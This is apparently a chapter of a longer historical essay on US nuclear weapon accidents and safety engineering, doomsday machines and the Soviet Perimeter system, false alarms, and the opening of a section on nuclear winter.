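But the prediction for Bravo was a best guess, which could easily be too low, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately used a high estimate of the fusion rate. They had therefore already allowed for a good deal of error.

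## Nuclear accidents and the always/never problem

Once the United States had a stockpile of atomic bombs, its engineers had to worry about a bomb exploding when nobody had ordered it to. The armed forces wanted weapons that would always explode when the president gave the order and never explode otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because, as Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a switch that might prevent an accident might also break in wartime and leave the weapon a dud. (Weaver works at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs the safety devices in American nuclear weapons.)

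A weapon that has to be ready within minutes is particularly hard to keep safe, because its owners can't store it in pieces and often keep it near electrical power and a lot of aircraft or rocket fuel.

### Sealed weapons and airborne alert

In many early bombs the nuclear core was a removable capsule. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, explains that crews carried the capsule separately and usually put it into the bomb during the flight. If the bomber crashed before the capsule was inserted, the bomb's conventional explosive might go off, but there could be no nuclear explosion. This precaution mattered because accidents were frequent. Weaver counts five in 1950 alone and more than 30 accidents and lesser incidents from 1951 to 1960.

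In the late 1950s American factories began to build the core into the weapon permanently. These "sealed-pit" weapons also worked in missiles, where nobody could insert a capsule in flight. Donnell (2011) adds in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that they needed less maintenance and suited forces on alert. Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, wanted some of them armed at all times in case of a surprise Soviet attack, so it kept armed B-52s in the air around the clock under a programme called airborne alert.

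Only switches and similar devices now kept these weapons from exploding, but senior officers were confident that this was enough. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records, includes several of their assurances. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, who had blamed the wind for the fallout from Bravo, warned, though, that a crash might scatter plutonium.

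Sandia's engineers were less sure. A 1959 study, apparently by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Leaving out human error, Carlson put the chance of a spontaneous explosion at one in a hundred million. He feared that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war, or that public outcry would force the armed forces to reduce their readiness.

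### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up. Three of the eight crew died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons, roughly 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie that describes what happened to the first bomb.

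1. As the bomb bay twisted, it pulled out a safety pin. A crew member would normally have done this from the cockpit with a cord.
2. The bomb fell clear, which pulled out a cable, and a generator began to supply power.
3. Switches that respond to air pressure operated, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. The batteries came on, including the high-voltage battery needed to fire the bomb.
5. The bomb hit the ground, and a switch in it sent the signal to fire.

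One more device, the ready/safe switch, was still set to "safe" and stopped the signal. The crew would have changed it from the aircraft if they had meant to use the bomb.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The bomb hit the ground and broke apart. The impact turned the indicator on its ready/safe switch to "armed", but also damaged the contacts the switch needed to work. Brodie wrote that this bomb's ordinary explosive went off, but according to the Defense Department's summary, there was no explosion. The Air Force dug down 50 feet without finding one of the parts containing uranium, and then bought the right to stop anyone else digging there.

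People still disagree about how close the first bomb came to exploding. The physicist Ralph Lapp claimed that five of its six safety mechanisms had failed. *Brush with Catastrophe?* reports that Schroeer, at the University of North Carolina, doubted that either bomb could have gone off, while Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, said he had seen a classified document that supported Lapp. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, corrected several errors in a popular account of the accident but agreed with its main point. He counted three failures among four safety mechanisms and wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013), Robert McNamara, a former Secretary of Defense, said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through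 six of seven steps. Lapp, Jones and McNamara gave different totals, but in each count only one safety mechanism or step remained.

The remaining switch was not very reliable. A 28-volt signal would turn it, and loose wires in a damaged aircraft might supply one. Engineers in an internal Sandia film said such switches had operated by accident in about 30 incidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that in 1962 four bombs of another type came off an aircraft overseas with their switches set to "armed". After a long investigation, one of Stevens's staff found that a loose nut in the aircraft had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming wire.

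None of this shows how likely the switch at Goldsboro was to fail. Estimating that would require knowing how many of these switches were in service and how they behaved when a bomber broke up. Jones and McNamara may also have had reasons to stress the danger. Jones's department wanted new safety designs. McNamara was arguing against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons when he told a 1963 meeting that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion. But both were speaking in private to people who could check their claims, and the first bomb was probably one electrical fault away from a full explosion.

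Sandia had already designed a modification that would have helped by removing the cords attached to the safety pins, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. Stevens reports that after the crash the Air Force took this type of bomb out of service until it had made the change. General Thomas Power, who commanded Strategic Air Command, had wanted to get rid of the cords in 1959 because he thought another arrangement would suit operations better.

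### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

The flights continued. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that airborne alert lasted another seven years after Goldsboro.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium (the National Security Archive says three, but searchers recovered one of the four bombs on land and another from the sea). The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Searchers did not raise the bomb from the sea until April. Before then, Air Force press officers spoke of "the thing that is not a bomb" because they were not supposed to mention nuclear weapons.

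Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule in Greenland. Fire destroyed its four bombs and contaminated the ice with radioactive material. The Pentagon ended airborne alert the next day.

In September 1980, a repairman in an underground missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's fuel tank. More than eight hours later, the fuel vapour exploded. The explosion killed one person, and searchers recovered the warhead intact.

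### Designing a weapon to fail safely

The core of an atomic bomb sits inside ordinary explosive, which has to detonate at many points at once to squeeze the core properly. A crash or a bullet would normally set off the explosive at only one point. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if such a detonation has no more than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

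According to Wellerstein, not all early American bombs were one-point safe. But he explains that one-point safety would have made no difference at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the bomb's own firing circuit would detonate the explosive as designed.

In 1968 Sandia set up a department to study how weapons behave in accidents. Earlier designers had assumed that a fire would melt the soldered joints and break the circuits, or that a short circuit would leave a dud. When the department's engineers burned and crushed real parts, they found that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity along new paths, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Nobody could list every possible crash and design for each, so the engineers looked for an approach that would keep a weapon safe even in an accident they had not imagined. They called it Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety,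 and it rests on three principles.

- **Isolation.** A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the weapon and keeps stray electricity away from them.
- **Incompatibility.** The way through the barrier is a switch called a strong link, which responds only to a complicated pattern of pulses that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The weapon does not contain the pattern until its crew sends it.
- **Inoperability.** No barrier can survive every fire, so the weapon also needs a weak link, an essential part that fails at a lower temperature. By the time the barrier gives way, the weapon no longer works.

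Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which breaks long before the metal around it melts. A weak link protects people by breaking, without anyone having to act during an accident, whereas the old ready/safe switch stopped the weapon only if it stayed in the right position.

### One in a million

In the 1950s a Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a limit of one in 125 a year for atomic bombs and one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs. In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set much stricter limits, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* still gives. Before the crew sends the signals to arm it, a weapon may have at most:

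- a one in a billion chance of exploding by accident during its whole lifetime in normal conditions;
- a one in a million chance of exploding in any one accident.

Suppose an arsenal of 30,000 weapons only just meets these limits. For normal conditions:

30,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.00003

This gives a chance of about one in 33,000 that any of the weapons explodes during their lifetimes, or about one in a million each year if they last 30 years.

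The risk from accidents depends on how many weapons have one. By these limits, a single weapon in a crash is as dangerous as a thousand undisturbed weapons over their whole lives. The United States has recorded 32 serious accidents. If each had exposed one weapon that just met the limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about one in 31,000, slightly higher than for the entire arsenal of 30,000 weapons in normal service. If every weapon in the arsenal had one accident, the chance would be about 3%. Keeping armed bombers on the ground therefore reduces the risk a good deal, even if the bombs are no safer.

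Showing that a weapon meets the limits is much harder. The record of 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion is weak evidence. If each accident had carried a one in twenty chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a one in five chance that none occurred. Many of those bombs also had no core inside. Engineers can't test enough weapons either, so they combine barriers. If each of two barriers fails once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million.

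A hot enough fire might damage both barriers, in which case their failures are not independent and it is wrong to multiply their probabilities. As with the safety cases that Ord and colleagues examined, most of the real risk probably comes from mistakes in the argument. Walske's limits, as he worded them, also cover only faults in the weapon. They would not have counted the 1962 incident, in which a loose nut in the aircraft sent the bombs what looked like a genuine signal.

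### Locks for weapons in Europe

Late in 1960, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos visited an airbase in West Germany with a congressional committee. He saw German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by one young American soldier. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. The National Security Archive (2014) retells the story from *Always/Never*, a film that Sandia made about its safety work.

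A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from using a weapon without the right code. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in Europe. The locks probably owed more to worries like Agnew's than to Goldsboro, since the order applied to weapons in Europe and the locks guard mainly against unauthorized use rather than crashes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, however, presents them as part of Kennedy's response to Goldsboro.

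Sandia's engineers kept the locks separate from the safety devices partly because the two have to work at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has committed to the target, while a lock should open as soon as the order arrives so it doesn't delay the attack.

The locks spread slowly to the most powerful weapons. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, says the missiles had no locking codes until 1977. He thinks the United States leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War.

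### Resistance

In the late 1950s Sandia proposed a device that would keep a warhead from arming until it sensed a real missile flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warhead less reliable. Sandia called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel (National Security Archive, 2022, citing Stevens's history).

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be either fitted with new safety equipment or retired. Stevens says that Washington responded with "mostly delaying actions". Fowler's colleagues took a board of burned and crushed parts to the Pentagon to illustrate his warning. Donald Cotter, a senior official there who had once worked at Sandia, reportedly answered, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

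In the formal review that followed, engineers could not calculate how unsafe some of the weapons were. Because there had been no accidental nuclear explosion, senior officials decided they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually as new weapons replaced old ones. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. By 1990, more than 20 years after Walske's letter, only half the stockpile had the new safety design.

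Even weapons with the new equipment did not always benefit from it. The F-4 fighters that carried the B61-5 bomb in Europe could not send the complicated signal that the bomb's strong link required. Stevens wanted ground crews to send the signal as late as possible, but the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when it loaded the bomb. This left the aircraft on alert with one of the bomb's two main protections switched off.

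Some of this resistance was reasonable. A retrofit cost money, and a weapon that failed in war could endanger the country too. When experts wanted a less sensitive explosive in the W-88 submarine warhead in the 1980s, the Navy refused because the extra weight would have shortened each missile's range or reduced the number of warheads it could carry. But the lack of an accidental nuclear explosion, which officials repeatedly cited, was poor evidence of safety.

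### Perrow, Sagan and their critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresees, and failures spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

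Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where the work is dangerous but serious accidents are rare. They attributed the low accident rate to backups for people and equipment, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who prioritized safety.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favour the optimists, since there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. If they were right, there should have been few close calls. Sagan found many, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One night during the crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The alarm he raised set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin,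 and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

Sagan also found that some backups created new dangers. The bomber at Thule watched an early-warning radar station so that, if headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked it. But if one of the bomber's own weapons had exploded nearby, headquarters might have lost contact with both and mistaken the accident for an attack. Sagan thought military organisations learned less from such episodes than they should have, partly because people hid mistakes to avoid blame. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, though he acknowledged that no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

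La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. His group had described how some unusually reliable organisations worked, but had never claimed that copying them could prevent every accident. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book and thought it had improved his theory by paying more attention to power and self-interest. Other critics object that Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that the accident has not happened yet. The optimists have a similar difficulty with close calls. At Goldsboro the last switch worked when all the others had failed, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

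The loose nut of 1962 is a good example of the interactions Perrow had in mind, since no designer would expect a disused heating circuit to arm a bomb. The reaction to Fowler's letter fits Sagan's point about self-interest. But Sandia's later designs suggest that engineers can guard against interactions they don't foresee. They can use a weak link without predicting which wires will touch, as long as they are right about which part will fail first.

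### Why the weapons stayed

These accidents endangered Americans directly, and officials knew it by 1961 at the latest. They responded with locks, new switches and changes to the alert, but they kept the weapons. When Nixon gave up germ weapons, he still had nuclear weapons to rely on, but nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute.

The danger of accidents mainly changed how the armed forces handled nuclear weapons, particularly where a change barely reduced readiness. The United States could end airborne alert overnight in 1968 partly because it also had missiles in silos and submarines by then. A safer W-88 warhead would have meant shorter range or fewer warheads per missile, and the Navy kept the original design.

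Rivals also faced the risk of accidents. McNamara said in 1963 that the Soviet Union was probably spending less than the United States to prevent an accidental launch, which might have hit an American city. In the mid-1990s, Sandia and a NATO workshop studied whether the nuclear powers should share safety methods. They favoured informal exchanges, but one risk they considered was that a rival with safer weapons might keep those weapons at higher readiness.

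## Doomsday machines and the Soviet Perimeter system

In the same decades that Sandia's engineers worked to stop nuclear weapons from going off without an order, some strategists thought about doomsday machines, which would retaliate without waiting for one. An enemy might doubt that a government would strike back once its own country was in ruins. The threat is easier to believe if a machine will carry it out and nobody can stop the machine, so the designers of a doomsday machine make it uncontrollable on purpose.

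### The advisers' report of 1949

A machine that could threaten everyone on earth was hard to take seriously before the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Edward Teller, Lewis Strauss and others wanted the United States to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and none of the eight who met that October endorsed a high-priority programme to build it.

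The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Its members worried more about what would follow if it worked. Once an atomic bomb could ignite the fuel, designers could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. Only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its size, and a ship could carry a much bigger one than an aircraft could.

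Six members signed a statement that the bomb "should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and that existing atomic bombs were an adequate answer if the Soviets built it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors.

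In the same report, these men asked for more atomic bombs, including some for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. Both statements are mainly about the slaughter of civilians. They say little about the danger to Americans, and each has only one sentence on radioactive contamination.

According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, supporters of the bomb thought the Soviets were bound to build one eventually, so a country that held back would at best become a second-class power. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, so American restraint could have prevented a Soviet bomb only by persuading them to stop. York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, nevertheless judged the advisers basically correct in arguing that American security did not depend on matching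 a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer described the committee's position more mildly. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him as saying it "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition". The statement he had signed in 1949 left some room for this, because it referred to waiting until world opinion changed. But by 1954 he had a strong reason to sound moderate, so the statement is better evidence of what he thought in 1949.

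### Szilard's cobalt bomb

*The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) is the transcript of an American radio program from 26 February 1950 in which four scientists discussed Truman's decision to develop the bomb. Hans Bethe warned that neutrons from hydrogen bombs would turn some of the air's nitrogen into radioactive carbon, which would last for thousands of years. Leo Szilard, a pioneer of the chain reaction, replied that it would take a very large number of bombs to endanger life this way, and that there was an easier method.

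Szilard proposed adding an element that absorbs neutrons and becomes radioactive for about five years. The explosion would throw it into the air as dust, which would settle over the whole earth. He calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be enough to kill everybody. Cobalt behaves roughly this way, so people called the idea the cobalt bomb.

Harrison Brown, the chemist who chaired the discussion, asked whether any nation would kill everyone rather than lose a war. Szilard didn't know, but he thought the threat might be enough. If the Soviet Union were losing, it could threaten to detonate its bombs unless the Americans stopped. He doubted that the Americans would dare to go on, so a country with such a weapon would be "invincible".

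Killing only Russians or only Americans with a cobalt bomb would be harder than killing everyone, because the attacker would need the wind to carry the radioactive dust to the right country. The officers at Loos had the same problem with chlorine. An attacker willing to kill everyone would not have to aim the dust.

Other scientists thought this was alarmist. According to Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, many feared that exaggeration would cause public panic. The physicist Robert Bacher complained in Engineering and Science's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that some of the events being discussed were physically possible but too improbable to take seriously at the time. Szilard's estimate also depends on dust settling everywhere, whereas the fallout from Bravo fell very unevenly. Szilard had shown that the threat was conceivable, but not that the weapon would work.

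### Kahn's imaginary machine

Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he described a version of Szilard's threat that no person would have to carry out. Air Force Magazine reprinted part of the book as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). In Kahn's hypothetical, the United States spends perhaps $10 billion on a buried device that can destroy all human life. The device is connected to a computer, which receives data from hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets off the device.

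Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from his work. A doomsday machine does very well on the first three. At $10 billion, about a fifth of annual US defence spending at the time, it is also fairly cheap. Accidents are a more serious problem, because a mistake in its computer program could kill everyone.

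Kahn's decisive objection to the doomsday machine was the lack of control over it. A threat that nearly always works still fails sometimes, and a failure of this machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Putting a person in charge of the trigger would not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world.

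He also thought a rival would copy the machine. In one version, the computer enforces a list of things the Soviet Union must not do. The Soviets then build their own machine with their own list, and the first item on each list probably forbids the other side from building a doomsday machine.

Kahn had worried that some colonel would hear of the doomsday machine and order one, but to his surprise everybody rejected the idea. They were less troubled by what he called a Homicide Pact, in which each side arranges to destroy the other automatically if war comes, although it would kill both populations too. Kahn thought this was because policy-makers "prefer being killed by the other side" to being killed with their own equipment. If he was right, blowback repels people more than retaliation does, even when the number of deaths is the same. But he was relying only on his impression of the people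 he talked to.

He also asked people to choose between an invulnerable defence with a 1% risk of starting a war by accident and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Wohlstetter reports that most preferred the vulnerable one. Governments that kept bombers on airborne alert had tended to accept a risk of accidents to make their forces less vulnerable.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

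The economist Thomas Schelling looked for a way to make a terrible threat believable without making it certain. He discussed this in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). He later illustrated the idea with two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse (retold in HNN's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*). They disagree, and each wants the other to give in.

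If two climbers are tied together and one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe it, because both would die. But the first climber can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and either of them might slip. This threat is believable because the step itself puts both of them at risk.

Suppose a government thinks a nuclear war would be 200 times as bad as losing a particular dispute. Starting a war over the dispute would be irrational, but the government might accept any risk of war below 0.5% if this would make the enemy back down. The enemy bears the same risk, and whichever side minds it more will probably give way first.

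Schelling's climbers can step back at any time, whereas Kahn's machine is always armed, even when there is no dispute to win. The chance of an accident is therefore part of the threat in Schelling's case, but in Kahn's it adds danger without any benefit. A crisis can still get out of control before anyone expects it, just as the ground can give way under the climbers.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet leadership worried that an American attack might kill it before it could order a reply, so it developed Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explains that the first missile carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The transmitter sent a launch order to the second missile, in Kazakhstan, which took off without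 any action by a local crew. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, based his account on interviews with Russians who designed and ran the system.

In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes the conditions for a launch, relying partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications.

1. The political and military leaders send a preliminary command. In peacetime the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible. It also gives a reserve command post authority to act if the other conditions are met.
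2. The reserve post confirms that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
3. It establishes that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
4. The post issues the launch order. Command missiles take off and broadcast it directly to the silos.

HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' site and a weaker source, adds that Perimeter can stand down. The system does so if the line to the General Staff still works and there are no further signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, on the assumption that somebody is alive to decide.

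Accounts disagree mainly about how much the crew in the reserve post had to decide. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic, which would have left the crew little or no discretion. Yarynich maintained that they had a real decision to make. David Hoffman takes the same view in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), writing that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but the leadership would not accept it.

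Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that support Yarynich's account. Officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a dangerous period and telling the enemy they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Podvig concedes that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew had. But the documents make it unlikely that Perimeter was the fully automatic system described in popular accounts, at least during the Soviet period.

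It is less certain how much protection the crew would have given. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and ignored it, which suggests that Soviet officers did not follow automatic orders blindly. But those officers could presumably telephone someone to check, while Perimeter's crew would face the decision only after losing contact with everyone who might have told them there had been a mistake.

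The United States had a similar arrangement that relied more on people and less on machinery. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions at home. The coded locks on American weapons would not have stopped them, because senior commanders held the codes.

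### Did it make war less likely?

Perimeter's defenders argue that it reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch quickly. A leader who fears that the first American missiles will kill him may launch as soon as radar shows them coming, even though the radar could be wrong. If he knows that retaliation will follow his death, he can wait for confirmation of the attack.

The argument is sound, but Perimeter was probably not the main reason for Soviet patience. According to Podvig, the plan to absorb an attack before retaliating dates from the late 1960s, well before the 1984 exercise, so Perimeter made an existing plan more dependable. Soviet radars gave too little warning for any other plan, and the planners did not need many of their weapons to survive an attack. Under the assumptions in one document, only 15% of mobile launchers would be left, but these could still destroy 80 targets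 in the United States.

It also created a danger, because leaders might send the preliminary command early in a crisis. Podvig says the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high", because it was not yet an order to launch. Once it was sent, a single accidental explosion and a failure of communications could look like the attack that Perimeter's crew were waiting for. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

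The secrecy is harder to explain, since a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. Stanley Kubrick satirized this problem in his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, using a doomsday machine that, as Ellsberg recalls, he borrowed from Kahn. In the film, the Soviet leader switches on the machine before announcing it, and a single American bomber sets it off. The real Soviet government kept quiet about Perimeter for years. Sixteen years after Blair's article in *The New York Times*, KPBS (2009) broadcast an interview that still presented the system as something few people had known about until recently.

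Soviet habits of secrecy may be enough to explain why Moscow did not announce the system. The military also had a practical motive, because an enemy who knew about the reserve post could plan to destroy it or jam its signals. If Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, the Americans did not need to know about it. Podvig doubts that they would have believed an announcement anyway. Washington was sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first.

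### The arithmetic of false alarms

A small yearly risk adds up if a machine stays on for decades. Suppose an automatic system has a 1% chance each year of firing by mistake, and that the years are independent. The chance that it gets through one year safely is 0.99, so over 30 years:

1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.26

That is about a 26% chance of at least one false launch over 30 years. To keep that risk below 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 3,000.

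*Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that American warning centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year in 1979–80 about possible missile launches. They judged that fewer than 100 a year involved a potential threat to North America. A machine that received 100 such alarms a year could have mistaken no more than one in 10,000 for an attack without exceeding the 1% yearly risk.

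Some false alarms looked convincing. On 9 November 1979 exercise data got into the live computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and appeared on screens as a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers established that satellites and radars had detected nothing. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles twice in one week. The Soviets had also mistaken a simulation for a real attack in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site simulated a Chinese strike to impress a visiting party official. Podvig says the army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

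The best-known case occurred on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. The software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm for reasons that a program that only counted missiles would not have taken into account. He thought the Americans would not attack with so few missiles or without a preceding crisis, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable.

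Podvig considers it an exaggeration to say, as popular accounts often do, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The General Staff also received the alarm and would probably have recognised it as false without him. At worst, the General Staff would probably have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions.

None of these alarms would have set off Kahn's machine or met all of Perimeter's conditions, because both respond to nuclear explosions and there were none. The alarms are evidence against systems that launch automatically on warning. Perimeter's false alarm rate was probably much lower, since no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. Somebody also had to switch Perimeter on. If it was active for only one month in 30 years, and the 1% yearly risk applied only then, the total risk would be about 0.08%. But that month would presumably be during a crisis, when the yearly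 rate might be well above 1%.

### Since the Cold War

A retired Russian general said in 2018 that Perimeter was still working and had been improved. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain, since the old reasons for waiting still apply.

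On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. We can learn little about Perimeter's current condition from Medvedev's remark, but it shows that a Russian politician now finds it useful to advertise the system.

Some Americans have also proposed a dead hand. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught at Air Force institutions, argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance. To save time, this system would have to act on warnings of an attack, whereas Perimeter requires signs of nuclear explosions. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are therefore a much more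 serious objection to the American proposal. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement, and neither provides for inspections. A president could also keep the final decision while relying on a computer's warning that an attack was under way.

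## Nuclear winter and attacks that would harm the attacker

In 1983 a group of American scientists argued that the superpowers might have built something like Kahn's doomsday machine without meaning to. If enough cities burned in a nuclear war, the smoke could block sunlight over much of the earth for months, causing what the scientists called nuclear winter. People in the country that attacked first would then go cold and hungry along with everyone else, even if the other side never fired back.

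### From burning cities to failed harvests

Apart from the wartime worry about igniting the air, early work on worldwide harm concentrated on radioactivity. In the Los Alamos report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to raise radiation worldwide to various levels. He assumed that the radioactive material would spread evenly, which would give the attacker's own people the same dose as the enemy's. A lethal dose everywhere would have taken an enormous number of bombs, though Reines thought his figures might be wrong by a factor of 20.

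Smoke could do worldwide damage with far fewer bombs, because a bomb only has to start the fire and the city provides the fuel. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, breaks the process into roughly the following stages.

1. The heat of the explosion sets fire to buildings, perhaps kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines.
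2. If there is plenty of fuel and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides at street level and drives a column of smoke upwards.
3. Rain washes out some of the smoke. The rest may reach the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further.
4. Near the ground, soot lasts for days or weeks. In the stratosphere there is no rain to remove it, and it can stay for years while the winds carry it around the world.
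5. Less sunlight reaches the surface. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and less water evaporates, so less rain falls.
6. Growing seasons get shorter and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

Even a small average cooling can ruin crops. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) gives the example of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption cooled the world by only about 1°C. The frosts that followed were so severe that Europeans and Americans called 1816 "the year without a summer".

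### The TTAPS study and "nuclear autumn"

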